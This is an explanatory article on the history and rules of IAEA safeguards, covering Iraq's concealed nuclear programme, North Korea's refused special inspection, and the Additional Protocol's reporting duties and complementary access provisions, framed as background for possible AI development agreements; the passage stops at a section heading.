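# IAEA complementary access to undeclared commercial and research sites, and whether AI agreements would need a similar power

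## What could inspectors not see before 1991, and what did Iraq change?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors around the world to check that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Most inspections take place at reactors, fuel plants and stores that governments have reported. Iraq was under regular inspection, yet it built much of a nuclear weapons programme without the inspectors finding it. Governments responded by negotiating the Model Additional Protocol, which since 1997 has also provided for complementary access. This allows inspectors to visit, at short notice, the other buildings around a reactor, a private manufacturer, a university laboratory and, in some circumstances, a place that no government has declared. Any agreement to limit AI development would face a similar problem, since a government could report some of its data centres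 but not others.

### What the safeguards agreement allowed

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires each of these other parties to make an agreement with the IAEA that puts the party's nuclear material under safeguards, the agency's system of accounts, measurements and inspections. A committee of member states negotiated a model for these agreements between June 1970 and March 1971, and the IAEA's Board approved it that April. Specialists call the model INFCIRC/153, after its number in the IAEA's series of information circulars. Agreements that follow it are called comprehensive safeguards agreements because they cover all the nuclear material in a country.

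Under such an agreement, the state gives the IAEA an opening inventory, describes its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of what enters and leaves them. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they can count and measure, looking for diversion, meaning the removal of enough material for a bomb. They aim to detect it early enough for other governments to react. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history prepared at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, the negotiators designed the system to follow nuclear material because they regarded getting it as the main hurdle to building a bomb.

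Inspectors could follow the material without seeing everything. The model text directs the IAEA to be cost-effective and to use instruments and other techniques "at certain strategic points". A strategic point is a place inside a declared facility, agreed with the state beforehand, where a measurement or a camera is enough to track the flow of material. On routine inspections, inspectors could go only to those points. An inspector who had just checked the fuel in a reactor hall had no routine right to look inside the workshop next door, or even the other rooms of the reactor building.

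The same model text gave the agency a much larger duty. Its opening paragraphs apply safeguards to all nuclear material in all peaceful activities, and the negotiators had rejected a proposal to limit inspection to the material that a state reported. The IAEA was therefore supposed to establish that a declaration was complete as well as correct, but it had few tools for doing so. Full safeguards began only once uranium was pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, so the agency learned little about mines and ore plants. States did not have to report factories that made enrichment equipment, which handled no nuclear material. They also did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material first entered it. The IAEA did not systematically read published sources for signs of hidden work. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect that everyone tacitly assumed that if a state cheated,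 some intelligence service would notice and tell the agency where to look.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited Al Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad where Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations Security Council Resolution 687 gave the IAEA rights of search in Iraq far beyond those in any safeguards agreement. Inspectors using these rights discovered that Iraqi scientists had been working towards a weapon elsewhere on the same site, in buildings that Iraq had never declared and no inspector had entered. The scientists had separated plutonium and worked on a neutron initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction in a bomb. They had also converted uranium into the chemical forms needed for enrichment, which raises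 the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For the enrichment itself, they had built and run equipment for electromagnetic isotope separation, in which large magnets bend a beam of uranium ions and the lighter ions follow a tighter curve than the heavier ones.

The bigger plants were elsewhere in Iraq, at sites the inspectors had never seen. Iraq had a uranium conversion plant at Al Jesira, electromagnetic enrichment plants at Al Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, a centre for developing gas centrifuges (another enrichment method) at Al Rashdiya, a centrifuge production plant at Al Furat and a weapons plant at Al Atheer. Several of these were unfinished when the war began. According to *Iraq Nuclear Facilities*, a fact sheet from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Iraq established 10 major nuclear installations and drew on more than 20 factories and state industrial establishments.

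Even with the Security Council's backing, the inspectors had difficulty making these findings. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) records that in June 1991 the second team, led by chief inspector David Kay, failed to get into the sites it wanted to see. The IAEA told its General Conference that year that Iraqis had removed material after the chief inspector ordered that nothing be moved. Photographs of the removal supported a strong suspicion that the material came from enrichment work, and the team left convinced that Iraq had an electromagnetic programme. Foreign intelligence helped a good deal. A briefing given to the first team before it left Vienna correctly identified Al Tarmiya as an enrichment plant but got the method wrong. Iraq continued to claim that its centrifuge work had taken place at Tuwaitha. The IAEA had long believed that the true location was Al Rashdiya, but could not report confirmation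 until 1995.

How close Iraq had come to a bomb is less certain. *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch, 2004) cites pre-war estimates that Iraq would need at least four or five years to produce enough fissile material for one weapon, and Kay's later testimony to the US Senate that the true figure had been 12 to 18 months. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*, a former inspector described an enrichment programme on course to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s. Kay's figure and the inspector's are compatible, since one bomb needs far less material than an arsenal. But both are projections, and none of Iraq's enrichment methods had produced weapons-usable uranium by the time of the war. The IAEA eventually concluded that it had no indication that Iraq had succeeded in making a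 weapon, in findings republished by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

Better inspectors working under the same rules would probably have missed the programme too. Iraq correctly declared the ore concentrate it bought from Niger and Portugal, but the agreement gave the IAEA no information about the more than 100 tons that Iraq produced at Al Qaim and sent to the conversion plant at Al Jesira. Iraqi scientists ran small experiments at Tuwaitha with material that was exempt from safeguards because the quantities were small. The workshops that machined magnet parts and centrifuge rotors contained no nuclear material, so Iraq had nothing to report. The foreign firms that supplied much of the equipment had no duty to tell the IAEA about their sales. Iraq had no firm obligation to mention Ash Sharqat, Al Furat and Al Atheer, because those sites had not reached the point of receiving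 nuclear material.

Other parts of the concealment were plainly illegal. Al Jesira and Al Tarmiya were already operating with nuclear material, and in July 1991 the Board found that Iraq had broken its agreement by failing to declare material and activities. But inspectors could not have discovered the breach through routine procedures. The only part they might have detected from the material accounts was Iraq's plan to take highly enriched uranium from a safeguarded reactor at Tuwaitha for a crash programme.

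The IAEA was partly to blame for what its inspectors missed. It rarely used its continuing right to re-check the design of declared facilities, and according to Hirsch it had not authorised its inspectors to look for covert activity. It had also almost never used its power to request access to undeclared places, though it is doubtful that this power would have helped. At least one government suspected Al Tarmiya before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues are not convinced that the IAEA could have followed up such a tip in 1990, because it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify requesting access.

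### Special inspections and North Korea

A comprehensive safeguards agreement lets the IAEA request a special inspection when it considers that the information available to it, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, "is not adequate for it to fulfill its responsibilities". The request can include places the state has never declared. If the IAEA's Board decides that access is essential and urgent, the state must grant it without delay, and the Board can report a refusal to the Security Council.

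In November 1991 Hans Blix, the Director General, asked the Board to acknowledge the agency's right to carry out special inspections and his intention to use it. The following month he told the governors that no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly, and that the agency would have to accept outside information, including intelligence, and examine it critically. The Board reaffirmed the right on 25 February 1992 but did not mention information from other governments, which openly disappointed Germany and Belgium. It also said that special inspections "should only occur on rare occasions". It is unclear whether the governors expected few states to cheat or wanted the power kept as a last resort.

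The IAEA carried out only one special inspection before 1993, in Romania, at the request of a new government that wanted to clear up what its predecessor had done. North Korea was the first contested case. It had already been running significant nuclear facilities without inspection when its safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, so the IAEA had to judge whether its initial declaration was complete.

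North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single campaign, at a plant in Yongbyon. Inspectors analysed the plutonium and wiped surfaces inside the plant to collect particles, a technique called environmental sampling that the agency had first used in Iraq. The results pointed to several campaigns. The United States then gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures near the plant that looked like disguised waste stores. Waste from earlier campaigns would have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made, so the IAEA asked to visit. North Korea replied that these were military facilities with no connection to the plant.

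When North Korea refused Blix's formal request for a special inspection, the Board declared on 25 February 1993 that access was essential and urgent, its first such demand. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board reported it to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but could not force it to. Talks between the United States and North Korea then produced the Agreed Framework, which froze the Yongbyon facilities under IAEA supervision.

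The IAEA made this detection under the old type of agreement, but it had two advantages that it would not have had with an enrichment plant in another province. The suspect structures stood close to a declared plant where inspectors could already take samples, and a government with satellites chose to share its pictures.

The episode also helps to explain why the agency so seldom asks for special inspections. When the IAEA requests one, it is stating that it does not find the government's account adequate, and other governments hear this as an accusation. A Director General therefore wants a compelling case before taking a request to the Board, but when a site is undeclared, the evidence is often inside the site that inspectors are asking to enter. Rare use makes the problem worse because, as Hirsch points out, invoking a power that an agency has hardly ever used signals extraordinary concern.

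South Africa, by contrast, let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary after it joined the NPT in July 1991. It had secretly built nuclear weapons, and before it admitted this, inspectors investigated a test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad where people repaired vehicles, and an abandoned experimental facility just outside the fence of the Pelindaba nuclear site. Their questions contributed to South Africa's disclosure in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six weapons. The IAEA found no sign that the country's declared inventory was incomplete. Inspectors had this access because the government wanted to be believed. The reformers in Vienna needed rules that would secure similar access from less willing governments, without an accusation each time.

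### Programme 93+2 and the new protocol

The Board could fix some problems immediately. In February 1992 it called on states to report a new nuclear facility as soon as they decided to build it, to address the 180-day gap. A year later it endorsed a voluntary scheme for reporting exports of nuclear material and specified equipment. Wider proposals met suspicion. When an expert advisory group recommended in 1993 that the agency search actively for undeclared work and borrow ideas from the newly signed Chemical Weapons Convention, India's representative spoke of "police on the prowl" and Germany's representative worried that the agency would look like an international police force.

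The Secretariat responded in late 1993 with Programme 93+2, a study due to produce proposals within two years. Its small staff calculated the cost of the existing system, arranged trials of environmental sampling in 12 countries and worked out what an expanded declaration by each state might contain. In March 1995 the Board agreed that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of a state's declarations, to give credible assurance that the state had no undeclared nuclear activities.

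The IAEA had to establish its legal authority for the new measures. The Secretariat advised against claiming this authority under a generous reading of the existing agreements, because each agreement is a treaty between the IAEA and one state, and the agency cannot settle its meaning alone. The IAEA could also have relied on voluntary permission, but states could withdraw it. In May 1995 the Secretariat therefore divided the programme into Part 1, for measures that existing agreements already allowed, and Part 2, for measures that needed a new legal instrument. The examples below come from the Secretariat's table of June 1996, which Rosenthal and colleagues reprint.

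| Subject | Possible under existing agreements | Needed new authority |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the nuclear fuel cycle | Reports on work with nuclear material at nuclear facilities | Reports on work without nuclear material, wherever it takes place |
| Buildings on a nuclear site | Descriptions in limited cases | A description of every building, with its contents and use |
| Makers of nuclear equipment | None | Their identity, location and output, and access to them |
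| Environmental sampling | Wherever inspectors already had access | At further locations |
| Visits without notice | Routine inspections at strategic points | Any other place on the site, during an inspection |

The Board let the Secretariat go ahead with Part 1 in June 1995. Part 2, which affected private businesses, took much longer. The Secretariat had already narrowed it that spring by dropping a proposed duty to describe commercial, industrial and military premises near nuclear sites. Brazil still objected that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, all of which would become liable to inspection. The Secretariat replied that it did not expect to ask for access to manufacturers' premises. Rosenthal and colleagues compare this assurance with the earlier expectation that special inspections would be rare. They see in both the risk that the agency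 would again acquire a right and then hardly use it.

In June 1996 Blix put a draft protocol before the Board. The United States wanted the Board to approve it, but most others wanted to negotiate. After twelve hours of debate over two days, the Board handed the text to a committee open to all member states, known as Committee 24. Apart from how far inspectors might go into undeclared places, the main grievance was unequal treatment. Of the 32 states that spoke in the June debate, 28 discussed whether the new duties should reach beyond countries with comprehensive agreements. Many states without nuclear weapons wanted them to, while India, Pakistan and China rejected the idea. Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain, all with large civilian nuclear industries, resisted American efforts to toughen the draft while the United States was not bound by it. In Hirsch's account, President Clinton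 broke the deadlock by committing his country to apply the new measures as fully as its position under the NPT allowed. This reassured the others that their companies would not face requirements that their American competitors escaped.

Committee 24 finished in April 1997, and the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May. The drafters chose the term "complementary access" because it sounded less confrontational than "special inspection", so that a visit would not by itself imply suspicion. The IAEA kept its existing power to conduct special inspections. The Board's approval bound no state, because each government still had to conclude its own protocol. By September 2002, according to the IAEA, 64 states had signed one, and 27 of those were applying it.

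## Which private firms and universities must a state report?

Article 2 of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) lists what a state with an Additional Protocol in force must declare, which is far more than its safeguards agreement alone required. Many entries concern nuclear sites, mines and stocks of uranium, but some concern organisations that may never have held nuclear material, such as a university department or an engineering firm that makes tubes. The state must find these organisations, collect the information and send it to the IAEA, because the organisations themselves have no direct duty to the agency.

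| Clause | What the state reports | Duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.a.(i) | Fuel-cycle research that the state funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that others do on its behalf | Firm | Within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, then yearly by 15 May |
| 2.a.(iv) | The scale of operations at each place engaged in an activity listed in Annex I | Firm | As for 2.a.(i) |
| 2.a.(ix) | Exports of items listed in Annex II and, if the IAEA asks, confirmation of imports | Firm | Exports every quarter; imports within 60 days of the request |
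| 2.b.(i) | Private research on enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain waste | "Every reasonable effort" | As for 2.a.(i) |
| 2.b.(ii) | Activities outside a nuclear site that the IAEA thinks may be connected with it, and who runs them | "Every reasonable effort" | When the IAEA asks |

### Research with state backing

The nuclear fuel cycle is the industrial steps that take uranium from the mine through the reactor to waste or reuse. Article 2.a.(i) covers research and development on conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, critical facilities (assemblies for experiments with chain reactions) and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. It also covers the processing of the more radioactive types of waste if they contain plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233.

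The clause applies only to work without nuclear material, but engineers can develop a centrifuge to an advanced level before they put any uranium into it, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004). These guidelines advise governments but do not bind them.

The protocol exempts "theoretical or basic scientific research", but it is often hard to tell where such research ends. The guidelines suggest that a state should report research if its success would have a direct application, and if that application is at least partly the development of one of the fuel-cycle processes. Measuring the speed of a chemical reaction to design a reprocessing method meets both conditions, while similar chemistry for recovering a medical isotope fails the second. A feasibility study or computer simulation can meet both without any laboratory work. The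 state should also report research on preventing reactor accidents, but not a study of how low doses of radiation affect health.

The guidelines interpret state involvement broadly, to include ownership, funding, administrative control and licensing. A state must therefore report a privately funded project if a government laboratory carries it out. Each entry briefly gives the project's title and number, the organisation, an address precise enough for an inspector to find, the state's connection with the work, the objectives and progress so far, and any foreign partner. The IAEA asks for a general description of the project, not technical details. When a project stops, the state reports it one last time.

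### Manufacturers and exporters

A state must report every manufacturing location that carries out any of the 15 activities listed in Annex I, whether the government or a private firm runs it.

The first entry is the manufacture of centrifuge rotor tubes or the assembly of gas centrifuges. Rotor tubes are thin-walled cylinders that spin in a vacuum inside the centrifuge, with an outer surface speed of around 300 metres per second or more. Another entry is nuclear-grade graphite, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. The annex defines it as graphite with a density above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre and less than five parts per million of "boron equivalent", a measure of boron and other impurities that absorb neutrons. The last entry is the construction of hot cells, shielded chambers in which operators handle intensely radioactive material by remote control. A hot cell counts if it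 has a volume of at least six cubic metres and shielding equivalent to at least half a metre of dense concrete.

The IAEA uses this information to check whether a state's industry fits its declared nuclear programme. For example, a state that makes rotor tubes but has declared no enrichment plant would have to explain who is buying them.

The Secretariat originally wanted each factory's annual production and capacity. American negotiators supported this because a large gap between the two could point to undeclared work. Belgium's representative expected companies to be reluctant to disclose actual production, and the German representative thought orders of magnitude would be enough. The committee settled on "scale of operations". Members agreed that the figures need not be precise but, as Rosenthal and colleagues note, never discussed what the phrase meant. The committee also dropped a proposed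 duty to report firms that only maintain sensitive machines. The Secretariat had argued that a country using these machines would certainly need someone to service them, even if it had bought them abroad.

Exports have a separate list, Annex II, with 42 pages of equipment and non-nuclear materials, from complete reactors to pumps. For each export, the state reports the item, the quantity, the date and where the buyer intends to use it. The importing state has to confirm these details only if the IAEA asks. The arrangement depends on the exporter's government, because the IAEA can ask for confirmation only of shipments that another state has reported.

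The two annexes treat graphite differently. Under Annex II, a state reports graphite exports only if the graphite is for use in a reactor and more than 30 metric tons go to one country within 12 months. Annex I has no such threshold for manufacture. The negotiators also removed the words "for nuclear reactor use" from a draft of the Annex I entry. Australia, the United States and Britain said they understood the entry to cover manufacture for any purpose. Germany's representative replied that avoiding too much detail sometimes helped a committee reach agreement.

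### Why private research has a weaker duty

The Secretariat's first draft required a state to report all fuel-cycle research, public or private, "to the extent known" to the state. Germany objected in December 1995 that many separate bodies in industry and science planned and paid for nuclear work, and that most of it needed no registration or licence. Japan added that a government could not guarantee the accuracy of what private companies told it. Other states wanted to make the reporting duty subject to national law. The Secretariat resisted this because a government could then pass laws that made the protocol ineffective.

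Rosenthal and colleagues describe the two extremes as a seriously weakened protocol and a substantial expansion of government control over private business. As a first step towards compromise, the Secretariat limited the reporting duty for private research to enrichment, reprocessing and waste treatment, which it regarded as the sensitive areas. In October 1996 Germany proposed moving this research into a separate clause with a weaker duty. The United States and most other speakers opposed the move, but the chairman adopted it in his next draft, and in January 1997 nobody objected. Mexico warned that the phrase "every reasonable effort" was imprecise and might create loopholes. Britain and the chairman answered that it meant a serious obligation. On their reading, a state must at least ask its companies, but may have done enough even if they do not answer.

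Private research on reactor design, fuel fabrication and conversion was dropped from the protocol. Manufacturers received no concession, though they are often private too. This is probably because a legislature can write a list of 15 manufacturing activities into law and a company can check its products against it, while research "related to enrichment" is much harder to define.

The weaker clause does little to help a government that is running a secret programme. When a company does research on the state's behalf, the stricter reporting duty applies even if the company is private, and concealing the work breaks the protocol. The clause is a more serious weakness when a company develops enrichment technology on its own initiative and its government is not paying attention.

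### Three organisations

A university laboratory that uses lasers to study the structure of atoms is doing basic science, so the state has nothing to report. If the group then wins a government grant to find out whether its lasers could separate uranium isotopes, and does its experiments with a substitute material, the state must report the project under 2.a.(i) as enrichment research. If a private sponsor paid for the same work at a private university, with no licence or other state involvement, the state would have to make every reasonable effort to report it under 2.b.(i). If the group started assembling laser enrichment equipment of the kind described in Annex II, clause 2.a.(iv) would also apply.

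The IAEA guidelines contain a similar example, set in the imaginary country of Ruritania. Researchers there are studying whether a laser method for separating stable isotopes, developed at a university, could be adapted to uranium. The entry, a few lines long, names the government laboratory doing the work and gives the funding as private. The objective is a feasibility study of two commercially available laser systems, due to be completed at the end of 2003.

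A state does not have to report the second organisation, a firm that makes carbon-fibre tubes for bicycles and drones, even if its machines could also make centrifuge rotors. Annex I takes its definition of a rotor tube from a part of Annex II that covers components "especially designed or prepared" for gas centrifuges. During the negotiations, the United States wanted the enrichment entries to include equipment that separates other elements but could be adapted to uranium. Germany replied that governments could not be expected to recognise every non-nuclear technology with that potential.

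If the firm starts making rotor tubes for a centrifuge company, the state must report the firm under 2.a.(iv), giving its location and roughly how much it makes. If the firm ships tubes abroad, the state must also report each export under 2.a.(ix). A self-funded project to design a better rotor comes under 2.b.(i).

The third organisation is a software firm. Annex I contains no software, and Annex II covers equipment and materials, so the firm can sell a general engineering program without appearing in a declaration. It becomes reportable only through research. In another Ruritanian example, a university is developing a computer model for a group of private utilities and the Ministry of Science and Industry. The model simulates how fuel burns up in a reactor. A software firm doing this work would be reportable under 2.a.(i) because of the ministry's funding. If the utilities paid for everything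 and the state had no other involvement, Article 2 would not cover the work, since reactors are not among the subjects of 2.b.(i). A privately funded simulation for developing an enrichment process would still be reportable under 2.b.(i).

### How governments find reportable organisations

Most governments can start with their own records. Ministries and research councils know which projects they fund, nuclear regulators know who holds a permit, and export-control offices see applications to ship the items in Annex II. These records are least useful for domestic manufacturing, because a company that makes high-purity graphite for customers at home may need neither a nuclear permit nor an export licence. The negotiating committee also accepted that general rules on industry, such as those on industrial safety, did not give governments enough authority to obtain information about private research.

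The national authority therefore has to look for such organisations itself. It can survey companies in likely industries and explain the rules to trade associations and universities, since a firm that has never heard of the protocol is unlikely to come forward. In the United States, specialists also search open sources for activities that may be reportable, then use the AP Declaration Helper tool to decide whether they are. American companies then report on standard forms. A handbook from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes a nuclear site where one building makes zirconium tubes, which hold reactor fuel. The site submits one form for the building, one for the tube-making and two general forms.

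Information also comes from abroad. When an exporting state reports a shipment, it names the place where the buyer will use the goods. If the IAEA asks the importing state to confirm this, officials there may learn of a company or laboratory they had missed. The IAEA also compares declarations with other information, including procurement data, and can ask the state to clarify an entry.

These checks matter because a "Nothing to Declare" entry can come from a state with no reportable manufacturers or from one whose officials never looked for any.

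### What the lists leave out

The annexes had gaps from the start. The Secretariat's draft of Annex I included the manufacture of beryllium, boron-10, enriched lithium and tritium, which are used in nuclear weapons or reactors but also have other uses. Tritium caused the longest argument. Japan wanted to leave it out, arguing that it was used in hydrogen bombs, which no country could build without first having an atomic bomb. Australia and others replied that tritium also boosts the yield of simpler fission weapons, which a reasonably competent newcomer could make. The Secretariat argued that tritium indicated the presence of nuclear material somewhere in the country. The committee omitted all four materials, but the chairman encouraged states to provide information voluntarily on items such as tritium, beryllium and boron-10.

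The duties are also narrower in the nuclear-weapon states, which accepted the protocol voluntarily. The version published by the UK government (2024) requires reports on manufacturers only where their work is linked to fuel-cycle operations in a state without nuclear weapons. The UK need not report a British firm that makes rotor tubes only for a British plant. The United States can leave out activities of direct national security significance, as Colin Powell, then Secretary of State, explained to the President in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002).

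John Carlson, an Australian safeguards specialist, argued more generally in 2009 that the lists were out of date. His paper, *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, is on the website of Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. Annex II reproduces the second revision, from October 1995, of a list kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries. The group had reached its ninth revision by the time Carlson wrote, and the IAEA has since circulated a thirteenth. A company may therefore need a licence to export a newly listed item that its government has no duty to report to the IAEA.

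Carlson also wanted states to report trade in dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses and appear on a separate suppliers' list. He proposed that they report refused exports too, because a failed attempt to buy equipment can be an early sign of a secret programme. The Secretariat's first draft had already provided for reports on dual-use exports, and its officials had told the committee that information about refused licences would be useful.

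The research clauses cover new technology better because they do not depend on a list of products. A state must report work it funds on a new enrichment method even if nobody had thought of the method in 1997. But if the research succeeds and a factory starts making equipment that matches nothing in Annex I, the state does not have to report that manufacturing.

The negotiators expected the lists in the protocol's two annexes to need changes, so they made them easier to amend than the rest of the protocol. The IAEA's Board can alter either annex on the advice of a working group open to all member states, and the change takes effect four months later without needing each state's consent. Egypt had wanted each state to approve changes itself, and Spain and Belgium disliked leaving the decision to a Board on which they did not always sit. The IAEA's revised guidelines of 2004 clarified what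 counts as research, after two years of comments from states and staff, but guidelines cannot add items to a treaty's annexes. In 2005 the Board created a committee on safeguards and verification, which Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) describes as a step towards updating the annexes. The committee made little progress and lapsed in 2007.

Carlson himself gave reasons for caution about strengthening the protocol. The major violations discovered since 1997 were in Libya, Iran and probably Syria, none of which had a protocol in force at the time, so they did not show that the protocol was deficient. Proposing a stronger version might also make it harder to persuade the remaining states to sign the existing one. Changing the main text would mean negotiating with every state separately.

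These are good reasons to leave the main text alone, but weaker reasons not to update Annex II, because the Board can do that by itself and exporters already work from the newer list. The absence of known violations in states with protocols is also weak evidence that the lists are adequate, because the IAEA is less likely to hear about items that aren't on them. The case for adding dual-use goods is less clear. Information about them would give the IAEA more signs of hidden work to follow up, but most of the trade has nothing to do with nuclear programmes, and someone would have to sort through the information.

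## When may the IAEA enter a place that nobody has declared?

The IAEA may ask to visit any location in a country with an Additional Protocol, including a factory or laboratory missing from the state's declaration. But the agency must have a question about the declaration, and at an undeclared location its inspectors may at first only collect environmental samples. If the government is unable to let them in, it may offer samples from nearby or some other way of answering the question. Inspectors have stronger rights at places the state has declared, especially on nuclear sites.

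Article 5 of the protocol lists the places inspectors may visit. Article 4 covers the reasons for a visit and the notice required, Article 6 covers what inspectors may do there, and Article 9 covers sampling over a wide area. The table follows the text in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997), the Director General's report to member states on the new protocol.

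| Place | Permitted reason | Minimum notice | What inspectors may do | What the state may offer instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site (5.a.(i)) | To assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities, on a selective basis | 24 hours, or two hours or less during an inspection or design check there | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | Nothing |
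| Mines and other reported holdings of material (5.a.(ii)) | As above | 24 hours | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, count and sample the material, examine records of it | Nothing |
| Reported manufacturers and laboratories (5.b) | To resolve a question about the declaration, or an inconsistency in it | 24 hours | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine relevant production and shipping records | Other means, without delay, if it is unable to give access |
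| Any other location the IAEA names (5.c) | As for 5.b | 24 hours | Take environmental samples; look around and measure radiation only if the samples leave the question open | Adjacent locations or other means, without delay, if it is unable to give access |

The state may ask for managed access at any of these places, for example to protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

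### Places the state has reported

A site is the area that a state marks out around a nuclear facility. The state must include the installations that serve the facility, such as waste stores and hot cells. Inspectors may ask to see any place inside the boundary, even if they have no suspicions about it. Under this rule, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see Iraq's undeclared buildings during an ordinary inspection.

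The state has the same firm duty to open uranium mines, ore plants and other places where it has reported nuclear material. This rule covers a private company, even if it has no connection with nuclear power, when it holds more than ten metric tons of raw uranium for an industrial use, unless the uranium is already in its final non-nuclear form. Inspectors may also visit decommissioned nuclear facilities to check that nobody could still use them to handle nuclear material.

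The duty to allow access is weaker for manufacturers and laboratories outside nuclear sites, which often have no nuclear material. The same weaker duty applies to an importer of listed equipment, once its government has confirmed the shipment at the IAEA's request. The 1997 text described this confirmation confusingly. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998), a list of corrections, clarified that the confirmation concerns exports reported by another state.

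In their Brookhaven history of the negotiations, Rosenthal and colleagues write that this rule also covers places outside a site that the IAEA thinks may be connected with the site. This makes it harder for a state to keep inspectors out of a building by drawing the site's boundary tightly.

### What counts as a reason

The Secretariat wrote three drafts of the protocol, and the chairman of Committee 24 wrote three more. The Secretariat's drafts gave the IAEA access to most places without requiring a particular purpose. Japan, Brazil, Egypt, Argentina, Belgium and Cuba wanted to allow access only when inspectors had a question or had found an inconsistency. Australia, supported by Greece, Sweden, New Zealand and Denmark, replied that inspectors also needed to check whether a state's declared nuclear programme matched the material it held or could produce. The Secretariat added that it had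 shown no tendency to abuse its rights, and that the Board could restrain it if it ever did.

In October 1996 the chairman proposed different rules for places with and without nuclear material. Where the state had reported material, the IAEA could visit to check that nothing was hidden there. Elsewhere it could visit only if there was a question or an inconsistency. Rosenthal and colleagues think most delegations accepted this division partly because governments already regulated places with nuclear material, while the other places were mostly private.

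The committee tried and failed to define "question" and "inconsistency", so the Secretariat decides when one exists, consulting the state where practical. Brazil wanted only a "significant" inconsistency to count. The committee left out "significant" because a state could have contested any request by arguing that the inconsistency was too small. Some states also tried to remove the reference to the "completeness" of a declaration. If they had succeeded, the IAEA could have questioned what a state had reported but would have had little basis for asking about a place the state had left out.

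South Korea proposed an even more damaging restriction. Under it, the IAEA could have sampled at places with no declared nuclear material only in response to questions that arose from the state's own information or from earlier visits. A published article or a tip from another government would not have been enough. The Secretariat objected that open sources were important to its work, and no other state supported South Korea. The IAEA may therefore base its questions on any information it has.

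Article 4 also forbids the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically". The phrase came from Japan, and some delegates did not understand the difference between the two words. It reflected a complaint about ordinary safeguards, which required the IAEA to reach a technical conclusion, usually every year, about each area where a plant accounted for its material. Many governments thought the IAEA sometimes did this by rote, without asking whether the work was useful. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that complementary access should not resemble this kind of accounting, in which inspectors take enough measurements to support a statistical conclusion.

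The ban does not protect any particular place from a visit. On a nuclear site, the IAEA can choose to visit any building, but it cannot routinely work through them all. Germany suggested choosing places at random, but the United States objected that a random choice was not a selective one, and the committee dropped the idea. An advantage of random visits would have been that nobody could take them as a sign of suspicion.

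When the IAEA has a question or finds an inconsistency, Article 4.d requires it to let the state explain before it asks for access. A good explanation may make the visit unnecessary, but asking for one also alerts a government that has something to hide. The IAEA may therefore ask for access immediately if it considers that delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Even then, it must not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain.

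### How much warning the state receives

The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice in writing, stating why it wants access and what its inspectors intend to do. Inspectors visit during normal working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. State officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them.

The IAEA can give only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances, when inspectors are visiting a nuclear site for an inspection or to check a facility's design and want to see another part of the same site. The Secretariat had originally proposed no notice in this situation. It argued that an inspector in a control room who asked what was behind a door should not have to wait a day, but accepted that staff might need time to open a building they rarely used.

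Belgium, Egypt, Germany and Japan initially wanted 24 hours' notice everywhere. Algeria then asked for 36 hours, and Egypt and Syria for at least 48. Argentina pointed out that arranging access to private property might take more than a day. The Secretariat answered that in field trials, inspectors already at a location had reached other places on the site within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. This showed that operators could provide access quickly, though a trial cannot show how a reluctant government would behave.

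Germany changed its position in January 1997 and proposed letting the IAEA shorten the notice to "two hours or even less". Australia wanted two hours as the minimum, while Japan suggested an exception for extreme cases, such as "hot pursuit" or a danger like the one in Iraq. The Secretariat thought "hot pursuit" sounded too dramatic. It also wanted to cover cases where an inspector saw something puzzling and asked for an explanation. The final text does not define exceptional circumstances, and the IAEA alone decides when they exist.

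Governments were already used to a 24-hour rule from the older safeguards agreements, under which the IAEA had to give a week's notice of most routine inspections but only 24 hours at non-reactor plants that held plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent. It could carry out some routine inspections with no notice. The protocol extended the 24-hour period to places that had never received an inspector. To prevent governments from using visas to delay visits, it also requires them to issue multiple-entry visas, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request.

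A state can remove documents or small equipment in a day, but it is much harder to remove every particle of uranium from a building where people have worked with it. This is one reason a right to take samples can be useful even after a warning.

### What happens at an unreported location

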